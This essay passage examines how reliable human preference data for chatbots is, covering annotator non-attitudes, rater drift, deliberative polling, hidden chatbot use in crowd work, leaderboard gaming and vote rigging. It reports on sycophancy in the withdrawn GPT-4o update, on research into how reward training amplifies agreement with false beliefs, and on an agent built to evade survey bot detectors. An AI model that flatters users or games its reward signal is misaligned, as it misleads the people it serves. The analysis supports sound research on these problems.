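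None of these rules determines how much each person should count. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of an AI system's development. For example, a developer might give patients extra weight on how a chatbot discusses illness. They want the public to decide such questions, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers can't override people's views with technical arguments. They also accept that formal voting rules don't solve the problem of finding and including people who usually get left out. As with any deliberative poll, some of the people a council most needs to hear from would decline the invitation.

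## Do the answers reflect what people really want?

Even a perfectly representative group can mislead a developer about what its members want. An annotator with no preference between two answers still has to choose one, and a user may reward a chatbot for flattery that does her no good. Participants in a deliberative poll have had time to think, but critics argue that group discussion can distort opinions as well as improve them.

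### Answers from people with no opinion

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have spent years refining how they combine annotators' judgements and hardly any time checking whether those judgements are preferences. They sort annotators' answers into four types.

A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion. An annotator who has never wondered whether chatbots should take sides on abortion, and doesn't care, will still pick an answer because the task requires one. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. An annotator may prefer a neutral answer after reading about political manipulation, but prefer one that takes a side after being annoyed by an evasive chatbot. A *measurement artefact* comes from the task rather than the person,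 as when an annotator misreads the scale. A *genuine preference* should stay much the same when the developer asks again or changes the wording.

The idea of a non-attitude comes from political science. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that when researchers asked the same people the same political questions months apart, many gave answers that looked almost random. Psychologists later showed that wording alone can create a preference. For example, people respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although they mean the same thing.

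Annotators may also have firm opinions but understand the question differently. If a developer asks which answer is more helpful, one annotator may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for practical steps. Each annotator's choices could be consistent, so asking again wouldn't reveal the problem. The developer would have to interview them or compare how different groups use the word "helpful".

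Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for the other problems by repeating questions, rewording them, changing the order of the answers and comparing responses to related questions. They tried the first two on existing data. In PRISM, which uses scores from 1 to 100, they found 44 cases in which a participant's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One participant scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

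The researchers judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be artefacts and one to be a genuine but unsettled view. These figures describe only the inconsistent cases, and how common those are depends on what is counted. In the main analysis, 20% of 683 pairs of similar items had scores at least 15 points apart, but in a check of about 44,000 pairs, 55% did.

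One test of rewording used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in one case out of six. One person gave 100 to a request for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Such inconsistency is alarming if developers use these ratings to decide what a chatbot should refuse. But the whole analysis used only seven pairs of prompts, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

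### What inconsistency proves

A person who gives different answers to the same question may still have a preference. Suppose an annotator mildly prefers neutral answers on abortion and picks the neutral one 75% of the time. If she sees the same pair of answers twice, she will contradict herself 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. Someone who picks at random will do so 50% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator, but with 20 repeats the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so a developer would need about 60 to tell these two people apart.

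Context can also explain some of the swings. PRISM participants often saw several answers at once, so a plain greeting may have looked good next to one answer and dull next to another. Consistency does not prove that a preference is genuine, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either will pass every consistency test.

The paper's most widely applicable claim is that annotators' inconsistency changes the overall result. To measure inconsistency more broadly, the researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They report that removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by about 13 points.

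The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the average by only half as much, or 6.6 points. In the appendix's simulated panels of five people, 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent annotators voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent ones did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be about 11%, and only the two counts together come close to 18.6%.

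The measure can also make careful judgement look inconsistent. Suppose an annotator gives 10 to a question about the history of explosives and 90 to a request for bomb-making instructions, then 10 to a question about how scams work and 90 to a request to write one. She is applying a clear standard based on how much damage the answer could do. But her ratings vary as much within each theme as they do overall, so they score no better than random ratings. Someone who gave 90 to everything about explosives and 10 to everything about scams would score as more consistent.

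Removing inconsistent annotators would also bias the sample in a way that the usual demographic checks would miss. Age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so the remaining annotators would have much the same demographic make-up. But they would tend to rate prompts as more harmful than the full group did, because the less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings. Removing those annotators corrects an error if they were careless, but it excludes a more permissive view if they gave lower ratings because they think harm depends on the details.

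Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces a better reward model. They also recommend a less drastic option, which is to let annotators say that they are unsure. A developer could also give doubtful answers less weight instead of discarding them. Either way, publishing the results with and without the inconsistent annotators would let others see how much depends on the choice.

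### Judges who change over time

Annotators' judgements might also shift with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend weeks reading about abuse and self-harm may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort over ones that suggest practical help.

Suppose a fifth of all judgements come from people under such strain, and that it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. Overall support for that answer would rise by three points, say from 50% to 53%. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this to a score gap of 0.12. If the chatbot started out equally likely to give either answer, strong training (with β at 10, as in the earlier example) would make it give the comforting one 77% of the time. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions wouldn't help, because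 their judgements would be biased in the same direction.

So far this is only a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out a method for auditing models and a plan for a pilot study, but report no data. The pilot would only check whether their measures of comforting language are reliable, so it couldn't show that strain had caused anything. Most of the evidence that this kind of work is distressing comes from content moderation, and people who compare chatbot answers may see much less disturbing material. A direct test would need records of what each annotator saw and when, which outsiders usually can't get.

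There is much better evidence that Arena's voters became harder to please. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between models that stayed the same throughout, such as dated versions that a company had promised not to alter. Any change in voters' verdicts on the same pair therefore had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

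Voters on Arena can click "both are bad" to reject both answers. This option received an average of 17.1% of the votes on these unchanged pairs, and its share rose steadily.

| Votes on unchanged pairs of models | Change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "Both are bad", all voters | +1.71 |
| "Both are bad", same voter over time | +1.90 |
| "Both are bad", first vote, by month of arrival | +1.25 |
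| Stronger model wins, when voters pick a winner (2024) | 0.00 |

The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years to compare directly, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. New voters probably don't explain the whole increase, because returning voters also became harsher. But voters who picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model as often in August as in January. They had raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing their minds about which answer was better.

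To test whether harder prompts explained the trend instead, Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language, topic and difficulty. The trend was similar, and it was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts. They couldn't compare identical prompts, because the public record leaves out the text. The record also identifies voters by network address, which several people may share, and it can't show whether voters wanted more from an answer or had just become better at spotting flaws.

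This doesn't make the later votes less sincere, since people who have used a better chatbot may really want more from the old one. But combining old and new votes is risky. A rating of "acceptable" from 2023 doesn't mean the same as one from 2024, so a developer who trains a model on both is mixing two standards. Models on Arena improved so much between May 2023 and August 2024 that a typical one from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the start. Yet the share of all votes that rejected both answers rose slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

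Pairwise comparisons largely avoid the problem, since raters only choose the better answer. To also measure whether answers are good enough, a platform can keep a few unchanged models in use and track how ratings of them change over time. When Chen and colleagues estimated this drift from other models' comparisons and subtracted it, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes for a given model fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

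### What pleases people and what they endorse

A person can sincerely like an answer that she wouldn't endorse after some thought. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she plans to leave her job and put her savings into a friend's restaurant. She may give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls the plan brave and a thumbs-down to one that asks about the rent. A year later, she may wish the chatbot had asked. A developer who relies on ratings given at the time of use sees only her first reaction.

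In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it after users complained that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2025), the company said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

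OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the full release, and those users liked it. Some of its own testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the positive ratings persuaded the company to go ahead, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. More ratings of the same kind would probably not have stopped the release, because the users enjoyed the answers and weren't just making random mistakes.

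Thumbs-up ratings may not have caused the flattery on their own. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is harder to measure, because the company would have to ask people again weeks later, and many wouldn't reply or remember the conversation.

Training can turn annotators' slight preference for agreement into a strong habit in a chatbot. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens, using "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with a user's false belief. For example, a chatbot might agree with users' mistakes 20% of the time before training, and annotators might prefer the answer that agrees over the one that corrects the mistake 60% of the time. The answer that agrees would then score 0.41 higher.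 Under the training formula from earlier, the trained chatbot would agree 27% of the time with β at 1 and 94% with β at 10.

Whether light training makes the chatbot more or less likely to agree depends on the average gap in scores between answers that agree and answers that correct, not on which kind wins more often. A few cases in which annotators strongly object to flattery can therefore outweigh many in which they mildly enjoy it. Suppose that answers that agree win 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. They win 54% of comparisons overall. But the Bradley–Terry formula turns 60% into a lead of 0.41 and 1% into a deficit of 4.6, so on average they score 0.09 lower, and light training would make the chatbot slightly less likely to agree.

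To measure how often the gap favours agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they repeatedly picked the highest-scoring answer from a larger set, the model agreed more often on those questions and less often on the rest. The reward models used for commercial chatbots may behave differently.

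Annotators may reward agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If they often share it, chatbots should flatter most when trained on ratings from people who judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so they may be poor judges of whether an answer should have contradicted them. Meta's paid annotators also wrote many of their own prompts, so the same concern applies to paid feedback. A developer could reduce the problem by having a second person judge the same answers.

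It could also subtract a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would keep the chatbot agreeing 20% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of correction changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing sycophancy from rising. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and must know which beliefs are false. If a user says that abortion is wrong and the chatbot echoes her to please her, there is no factual error to penalise.

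Another approach is to make annotators think harder before they answer. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that breaks an answer down into the choices behind it. For a question about abortion, one choice might be whether to treat it as a request for information or for moral advice. Annotators described how an AI assistant should handle a controversial or risky request, first after comparing four sample answers and again after working through the choices. Participants said the tool helped them see what an answer assumed and what the alternatives were. But only 15 people took part, and some of them wrote about philosophy or poetry instead of doing the annotation task. Participants may also have felt better informed without making better judgments.

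### Deliberation as a remedy

Fishkin's case for deliberative polling starts from Converse's finding that ordinary polls count non-attitudes as opinions. George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. A deliberative poll is meant to replace such answers with considered ones.

If deliberation replaces non-attitudes with real opinions, people's answers should fit together better afterwards. Suppose a poll offers three rules for chatbots: never give a political opinion, give one when asked, or volunteer one freely. These run from most to least cautious, so someone whose favourite is "never" should like "volunteer" least. If she ranks "when asked" last instead, she may have an unusual reason, or she may not have thought about it. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness,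 and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, compared participants' rankings before and after several deliberative polls. More of the rankings fitted a shared ordering of the options afterwards. The change was larger on less familiar issues and among participants who had learned more.

Fishkin's theory predicts this pattern, which also has a practical benefit because majorities can't form a cycle if everyone's ranking fits the same line. But a briefing that describes an issue as a choice between more caution and less could produce the same pattern by teaching everyone to see it that way, so more orderly opinions are not necessarily closer to what people value.

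The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised a more serious worry, that discussion drives like-minded groups to extremes. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with about 60 people in Colorado. Liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They recorded their opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and opinions within each group became more alike.

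Sunstein's explanation is that people in a group that leans one way hear more arguments for that side, adjust their views to keep the others' good opinion, and become more confident when others agree with them. This can happen even when nobody argues badly, and members may honestly feel that they have thought the matter through.

Defenders of deliberative polling reply that it differs from the Colorado experiment because its groups are mixed, it provides balanced briefings and moderators, and participants don't have to agree. Sunstein himself has pointed to these features as reasons why Fishkin's polls might avoid the effect. But mixing people at random doesn't guarantee balanced groups. If 60% of the public wants chatbots to stay neutral, about one in six random groups of ten will have at least eight members who want that.

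Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) tested the objection in *Deliberative Distortions?* by tracking each small group's opinion on each issue in 21 deliberative polls, which gave them 2,601 cases. The groups did not routinely or strongly show Sunstein's pattern, in which a group that begins on one side of an issue moves further in that direction. Nor did opinions consistently converge within groups or move towards those of socially advantaged members. Fishkin co-wrote the paper, so an independent analysis would be welcome, but the study provides far more evidence about actual deliberative polls than the Colorado experiment does. Any particular poll could still have the problem, so organisers should publish results by group and let others check.

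Critics also ask whether the changes last. If participants return to their old opinions within months, perhaps the weekend never really persuaded them. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy et al., 2024) followed up with the Americans who had met in Dallas in 2019. About a year later, participants still differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they said they had voted, which the researchers attribute to greater civic engagement. The event had some lasting effect, but that doesn't show that each changed opinion on policy survived.

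Considered opinions might be worth having even if they fade. Jurors forget much of the evidence after a trial, but nobody thinks this makes their verdict worse. Someone who in October understood the case for letting chatbots state opinions may have forgotten it by March and gone back to her first reaction, but her October answer was still better informed. If participants change back because they feel free of social pressure, rather than because they have forgotten the arguments, their later answer is more trustworthy. Organisers could find out which happened by surveying participants again and checking what they remember. Meta's 2023 forum surveyed people at the end of the event, so its published results can't show whether their opinions about chatbots later changed back, or why.

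The last objection applies even if deliberation works perfectly. A random sample can represent the public because it resembles the public, but deliberation changes only the participants' opinions. The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2015) argues in *Deliberation, Participation, and Democratic Legitimacy* that these opinions then no longer represent those of their fellow citizens, who would have to defer to people they didn't choose. More successful deliberation widens this gap. If support for neutral chatbots rises from 45% to 60% during a weekend of deliberation, the majority exists only among those who attended.

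Fishkin answers that the result of a deliberative poll is a recommendation from people who resembled the public at the start and then had the chance to study the issue, not an estimate of what the public thinks now. That justifies taking it seriously, but it doesn't give the participants a right to decide for everyone else. An ordinary poll of people who haven't studied the issue has a problem too, because it may give decision-makers an accurate measure of opinions that respondents barely hold.

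One way to narrow the gap is to pass the participants' reasons on to the rest of the public. Oregon has tried this with panels of voters who study a ballot measure and write a one-page statement for the official voters' guide. In a survey experiment on a 2010 measure to lengthen some prison sentences, Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues (2018) found that people who read the panel's statement became less likely to support the measure, which most of the panel had opposed. This was not a deliberative poll, because the panel wrote its statement together, but the result suggests that people outside the panel can be open to the arguments that persuaded its members.

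A developer could do something similar when it acts on considered opinion. Americans in Meta's forum, for instance, turned against having a chatbot say in every answer that it is a bot. Users who did not attend may still want that reminder and suspect that the company left it out for its own benefit. The company could show them the participants' reasons and let anyone still unconvinced turn the reminder on.

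## How can the results be manipulated or contaminated?

Some ratings are dishonest, and even honest ones can teach a chatbot to flatter people. An annotator can have a chatbot do her work. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, an outsider can cast fake votes, and a poll's sponsor can pick questions that suit its interests.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

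Someone who earns a fixed fee per task makes more per hour if a chatbot does the task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how common this is. They paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, then trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Using the classifier, they estimated that workers had used a chatbot for 33% to 46% of the new summaries.

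The lower figure counts only the summaries that the classifier rated at least 98% likely to be written with a language model, and the higher one counts any rated above 50%. With only 46 summaries from 44 workers, the true share could plausibly be from 20% to 61%. The researchers had also picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific and again estimated the share at about a third.

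More recent figures seem to contradict each other. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) report that their laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development saw clear signs of chatbots in up to 45% of submissions. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a Prolific-funded comparison of ten platforms with 5,200 respondents, reports that AI agents made up 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on each of the other platforms.

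Most of the gap comes from what each team counted. Prolific looked for agents, software that fills in a whole survey by itself. Someone who copies a question into ChatGPT and pastes the reply back is still a person, so an agent detector should not flag them. Prolific treats such people separately in its study's abstract and describes the evidence of chatbot help as in line with other recent work. Rilla and colleagues studied open questions, which people answer in their own words and where a chatbot saves the most effort.

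The 45% may also be too high. Rilla and colleagues report the same figure for the share of pilot study participants who copied or pasted something, which people also do for innocent reasons. In the main study they blocked copying and pasting, and only 4.7% of participants tried to do either.

In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They counted participants as likely chatbot users if they admitted using one, pasted text into every open question, or both copied a question and pasted in a passage from elsewhere. By this measure, 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk were likely chatbot users. No participant used an agent. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* puts the Prolific figure at about 9%, using keystroke records from 928 people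 between May and July 2025. So roughly 8% to 9% of Prolific participants were probably getting outside help with open questions in 2025, and Mechanical Turk was close to useless for such questions.

The share of participants who are AI agents is less certain. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If people online also fail 2.4% of the time and the tests catch every agent, agents made up about 4% to 40% of participants. But people online may pay less attention and fail more often, which would make the true share lower.

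A low count of AI-completed surveys is reassuring only if the detector works. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys Scientists Rely On* reports that the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that escaped detection 99.8% of the time, though that doesn't mean many people are using such agents. In a trial of Prolific's detector, it caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and misjudged none of the 124 completed by people, the study's lead author told Retraction Watch for *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, noted that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and said that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it.

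Two of the study's authors work at Prolific, which sells access to survey participants. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, its chief executive, Bradley (2026), uses the results to argue that panels like Prolific's are better value. The finding may still be right. An outside researcher told Retraction Watch that the work was rigorous, and the suspect answers on Mechanical Turk were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts. But the study needs to be repeated by researchers with no commercial interest in the result.

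### What this does to preference data

Much of this evidence comes from surveys and summaries. An annotator comparing two answers can ask a chatbot which is better and just click its choice, which leaves no text to examine.

Written explanations, which NVIDIA and Meta both asked for, are a weaker check than they used to be, because a chatbot can write a good explanation for a choice that the annotator made at random. In Xu and Malkin's survey, respondents who had likely used a chatbot wrote longer and more polished answers than the others, but only 67% of them got a simple multiple-choice question about the text right, compared with 91% of everyone else. The chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all got it right, so these respondents had probably clicked carelessly and used a chatbot only for the writing.

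Speed doesn't give them away either. Likely chatbot users took about four minutes longer than other people, although that difference could be chance. Yet when Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect written answers online, 28 of the 44 who had noticed chatbot use named unusually fast completion as a sign of it. (Nine of the 155 people who took that survey admitted to using AI to fill in parts of it.)

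Annotators who click at random distort the results less than those who let a chatbot choose for them. Suppose that 45% of annotators prefer an answer that lays out the arguments on abortion to one that takes a side. If a tenth of all annotators click at random, the developer will measure 45.5%. If a tenth instead use another company's chatbot, and it always picks the neutral answer, the developer will measure 50.5% and conclude that most people want neutrality. Hiring more annotators of the same kind would only make the wrong figure look more precise.

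Asking people not to use AI seems to help a little. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked looked like chatbot users, compared with four of the 50 they didn't ask, but the groups are too small to rule out chance. In the 2023 follow-up on Prolific, asking participants directly and showing the text as an image together cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked badly. At least 27.5% of participants still seem to have used a chatbot, and 29% gave worthless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

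Xu and Malkin had more success when they asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 likely chatbot users chose a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 participants did, and they more often named a relative or friend. The question will stop working once enough people hear about it.

Chatbots are less of a threat to the discussions in a deliberative poll, because it is hard to send one to a video call with nine other people. They could still fill in the surveys before and after the discussions. The control group is the most vulnerable, because its members answer two questionnaires without having to talk to anyone.

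### Developers who pick their best score

A high Arena ranking is good advertising, so developers have a reason to work on their score as well as their model. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that Arena had let a few developers test many unreleased versions of a model and keep the weaker scores private. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in one month before the release of Llama 4.

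A developer can get a higher score by testing many versions of a model and using only the highest result, even if the versions are all equally good. A score based on 2,000 votes has a typical random error of about 8 points, so the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 16 points too high on average, whereas the score of a single model would have no such upward bias.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that this bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. That is fair, since the average error falls below 2 points if the chosen model collects another 18,000 votes. But LMArena used to announce the scores of such models after 2,000 votes, so the inflated score would appear at launch, when customers and journalists are most likely to look.

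Fresh votes don't help if the versions really differ. If one of the 27 writes longer, friendlier answers and Arena's visitors like that, it will keep winning however many people vote. The developer will then have picked a style that suits Arena's visitors but may not suit anyone else. Something like this happened with Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had entered a version customised "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. Arena then added the version that the public could download.

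Singh and colleagues also objected to how unevenly Arena shared its data. They estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of it and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. Arena showed the big companies' models more often and retired more of the open ones. It had quietly dropped 205 of the 243 models, but its official list of retired models included only 47.

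To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9%. This large gain supports the claim that a company can get better at Arena by training on Arena data, but the test closely resembles the training material. It is unclear how far the same model would climb in the live ranking, because visitors keep bringing new prompts.

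Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that had entered its own models and thought Arena was showing them too rarely. They disclose this, and the team also includes people from Princeton, Stanford and other universities. Motives don't affect the count of private versions, but they might affect the researchers' judgement of what is fair.

LMArena rejected the conclusions, saying in a statement quoted by The Decoder that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps developers to "optimize for millions of people's preferences". This argument assumes that Arena's votes are a good measure of what people want, which its critics doubt. LMArena did promise to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, and to mark retired models.

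LMArena has since tightened its rules. By September 2025, it was keeping a public log of changes to its method. Under rules updated in April 2026, a developer that tests a model before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same one, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. That deals with the Llama 4 problem, but a developer can still enter 27 versions and release the one with the luckiest score. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to cap the number of versions, perhaps at three at a time, and to publish every score permanently so that readers could see how many attempts a high score had taken.

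### Fake votes and close rankings

An outsider with no model of their own could change a ranking by voting dishonestly. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this on a copy of Arena's public record of about 1.7 million votes, to avoid spoiling the real one. A few hundred false votes, or a few hundredths of one per cent of the total, could move a model up the ranking. The researchers had warned Arena in September 2024. The simulation doesn't show whether anyone has rigged votes this way, or whether the method would get past Arena's present defences.

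Arena already looks for bots and unusual voting patterns, and it throws out votes if an answer reveals which model wrote it. A daily limit on votes from each network address would stop the crudest kind of rigging, which takes more than 10,000 votes to move a model up one place. It would do less against methods that need only a few hundred. Requiring people to log in before voting would make fake voters easier to trace, but it would put off some of the casual visitors Arena depends on.

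A few votes can decide which model ranks first, even when nobody cheats. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing as few as two votes from one set of 57,477 Arena votes changed the leader. In both votes, the same GPT-4 version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it overtook another GPT-4 version and came first.

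This is less serious than it sounds. Suppose a model has fought 4,000 battles and loses one that it had a 90% chance of winning. Removing that defeat raises its Elo score by about 0.2 points. Removing two such defeats raises it by about 0.4 points, and a model with that lead should win 50.06% of its battles against the runner-up. The two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, and one happened to be listed first. Removing or adding two votes could not overturn a lead of 50 points.

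People too readily treat first place as a fact about the model. Arena also publishes better rankings that allow for the margin of error, but Huang and colleagues found cases where a model lost its sole lead even in these after they dropped a small fraction of the votes. It is more sensible to treat models a few points apart as equal.

Rankings on Arena's sister sites were slightly harder to change. It took 18 of 10,501 votes to change the leader for web design, and 28 of 29,845 for questions about images. On MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions with expert judges, it took 92 of 3,355, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues credit the experts and the careful questions. The number of models may also matter, since MT-bench compared only six, and a short list is less likely to have two near-identical models at the top.

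### Sponsors who write the questions

Whoever pays for a poll can influence the result without faking answers. The sponsor may decide what to ask, what participants read beforehand and which options participants can choose from.

Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots gives an idea of how much the choice of options affects the results. German support for drawing on national organisations' perspectives was 30% without an exception for human rights and marginalised groups, and 70% with it. Readers can see this difference because the forum included both versions, but a sponsor could have offered only one and truthfully reported that figure alone.

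A sponsor can also split the opposition. At the same forum, more Americans wanted a chatbot to keep reminding users that it is a bot than wanted a single notice, but those who wanted reminders disagreed about how often they should appear. A company that disliked reminders could announce that the single notice had come first.

The agenda is harder to judge than the wording. The 2023 forum had no proposal on whether a chatbot should take a side on abortion. There is no sign that Meta was avoiding the answer, and 36 proposals can't cover everything. Still, a participant who thought this was the most important question could not add it to the survey.

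Deliberative polls have some protection against a slanted briefing because an advisory group checks the material. The group may include non-profits with no product to sell, as it did for the industry-wide forum of 2025. Good advisers will notice if the case for opinionated chatbots gets a vivid example and the case against gets a dull sentence. They are less likely to notice a missing question, especially if the sponsor settled the agenda before they joined. The strength of this protection also depends on who picks the advisers.

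Independent reporting also helps. Stanford researchers co-wrote the report on the 2023 forum and published the control group's answers alongside the participants', so readers can see that the German participants and controls were poorly matched. A company would hardly have mentioned this in a press release. The Stanford lab has now run several forums with Meta and may want to run more, so it isn't fully independent, but it is far more independent of Meta than Prolific's researchers were of Prolific.

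Democracy Technologies noted that it was new for a private company to start a deliberative poll about its own products. That is also a reason to treat the results with care, since Meta had a stake in the answers. Coyne suggests a company could keep its distance from the process, but to do that Meta would have to let somebody else choose the questions. Publishing the results counts in Meta's favour, but the company still controls the agenda.

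A sponsor could also run several polls and publish the one it likes. If opinion is evenly split and a company polls 400 people five times, there is a 49% chance that at least one poll will show 53% or more on the company's side. Few sponsors would pay for five deliberative polls, but ordinary surveys are cheap. Announcing each poll and its questions in advance, which researchers call preregistration, would make it obvious if one went unpublished. Prolific preregistered its comparison of platforms.

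### What an outsider could detect

Some of these problems leave evidence in public, while others leave it only with the company that has a reason to keep quiet.

| Problem | Evidence it leaves | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes an annotator's answers | Pasted text, similar wording, keystroke records | Mainly the buyer or platform |
| A chatbot chooses between two answers | Almost none | Perhaps nobody |
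| A developer tests many private versions | Unnamed models that appear in Arena's battles | Outsiders, with months of work |
| Someone rigs votes | Unusual patterns by voter or network address | Mainly Arena |
| A ranking depends on a few votes | The votes themselves | Anyone, if Arena releases them |
| A sponsor slants the briefing | The briefing | Anyone, if the sponsor publishes it |
| A sponsor leaves out a question | Earlier drafts of the agenda | The sponsor and perhaps its advisers |

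A fragile ranking is the easiest problem to detect. Huang and colleagues' check takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. Singh and colleagues needed far more effort to detect private testing. Their work included collecting thousands of battles from the site themselves, and they still needed Arena's public data for most of the analysis, so critics would know less if Arena released less data.

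Paid annotation is the hardest of the three methods for outsiders to check. Developers rarely publish individual judgements, and even a complete list wouldn't show who or what had made them. Keystroke records would help, but collecting them means surveilling the workers, and Mercor's contractors are already suing over something similar. A vendor could let an independent auditor test a sample of its annotators in person and compare their choices with the ones they make at home.

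Readers can find omissions in a deliberative poll's published briefing by comparing it with what the company's critics say, but they have no similar way to find out which questions the sponsor rejected early on. Organisers could easily fix this by publishing the rejected proposals, the reasons for rejecting them and the name of whoever made the decision.

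## What do developers and lawmakers do with the results?

An annotator's choice goes straight into the data used to train the reward model, so it can change how a chatbot behaves without anyone making a further decision about it. By then, the buyer has made the important decisions by writing the instructions, selecting the answers that annotators compared and discarding judgements it didn't trust. If the guidelines favour neutrality on abortion, even thousands of annotators can only make the chatbot more reliably neutral.

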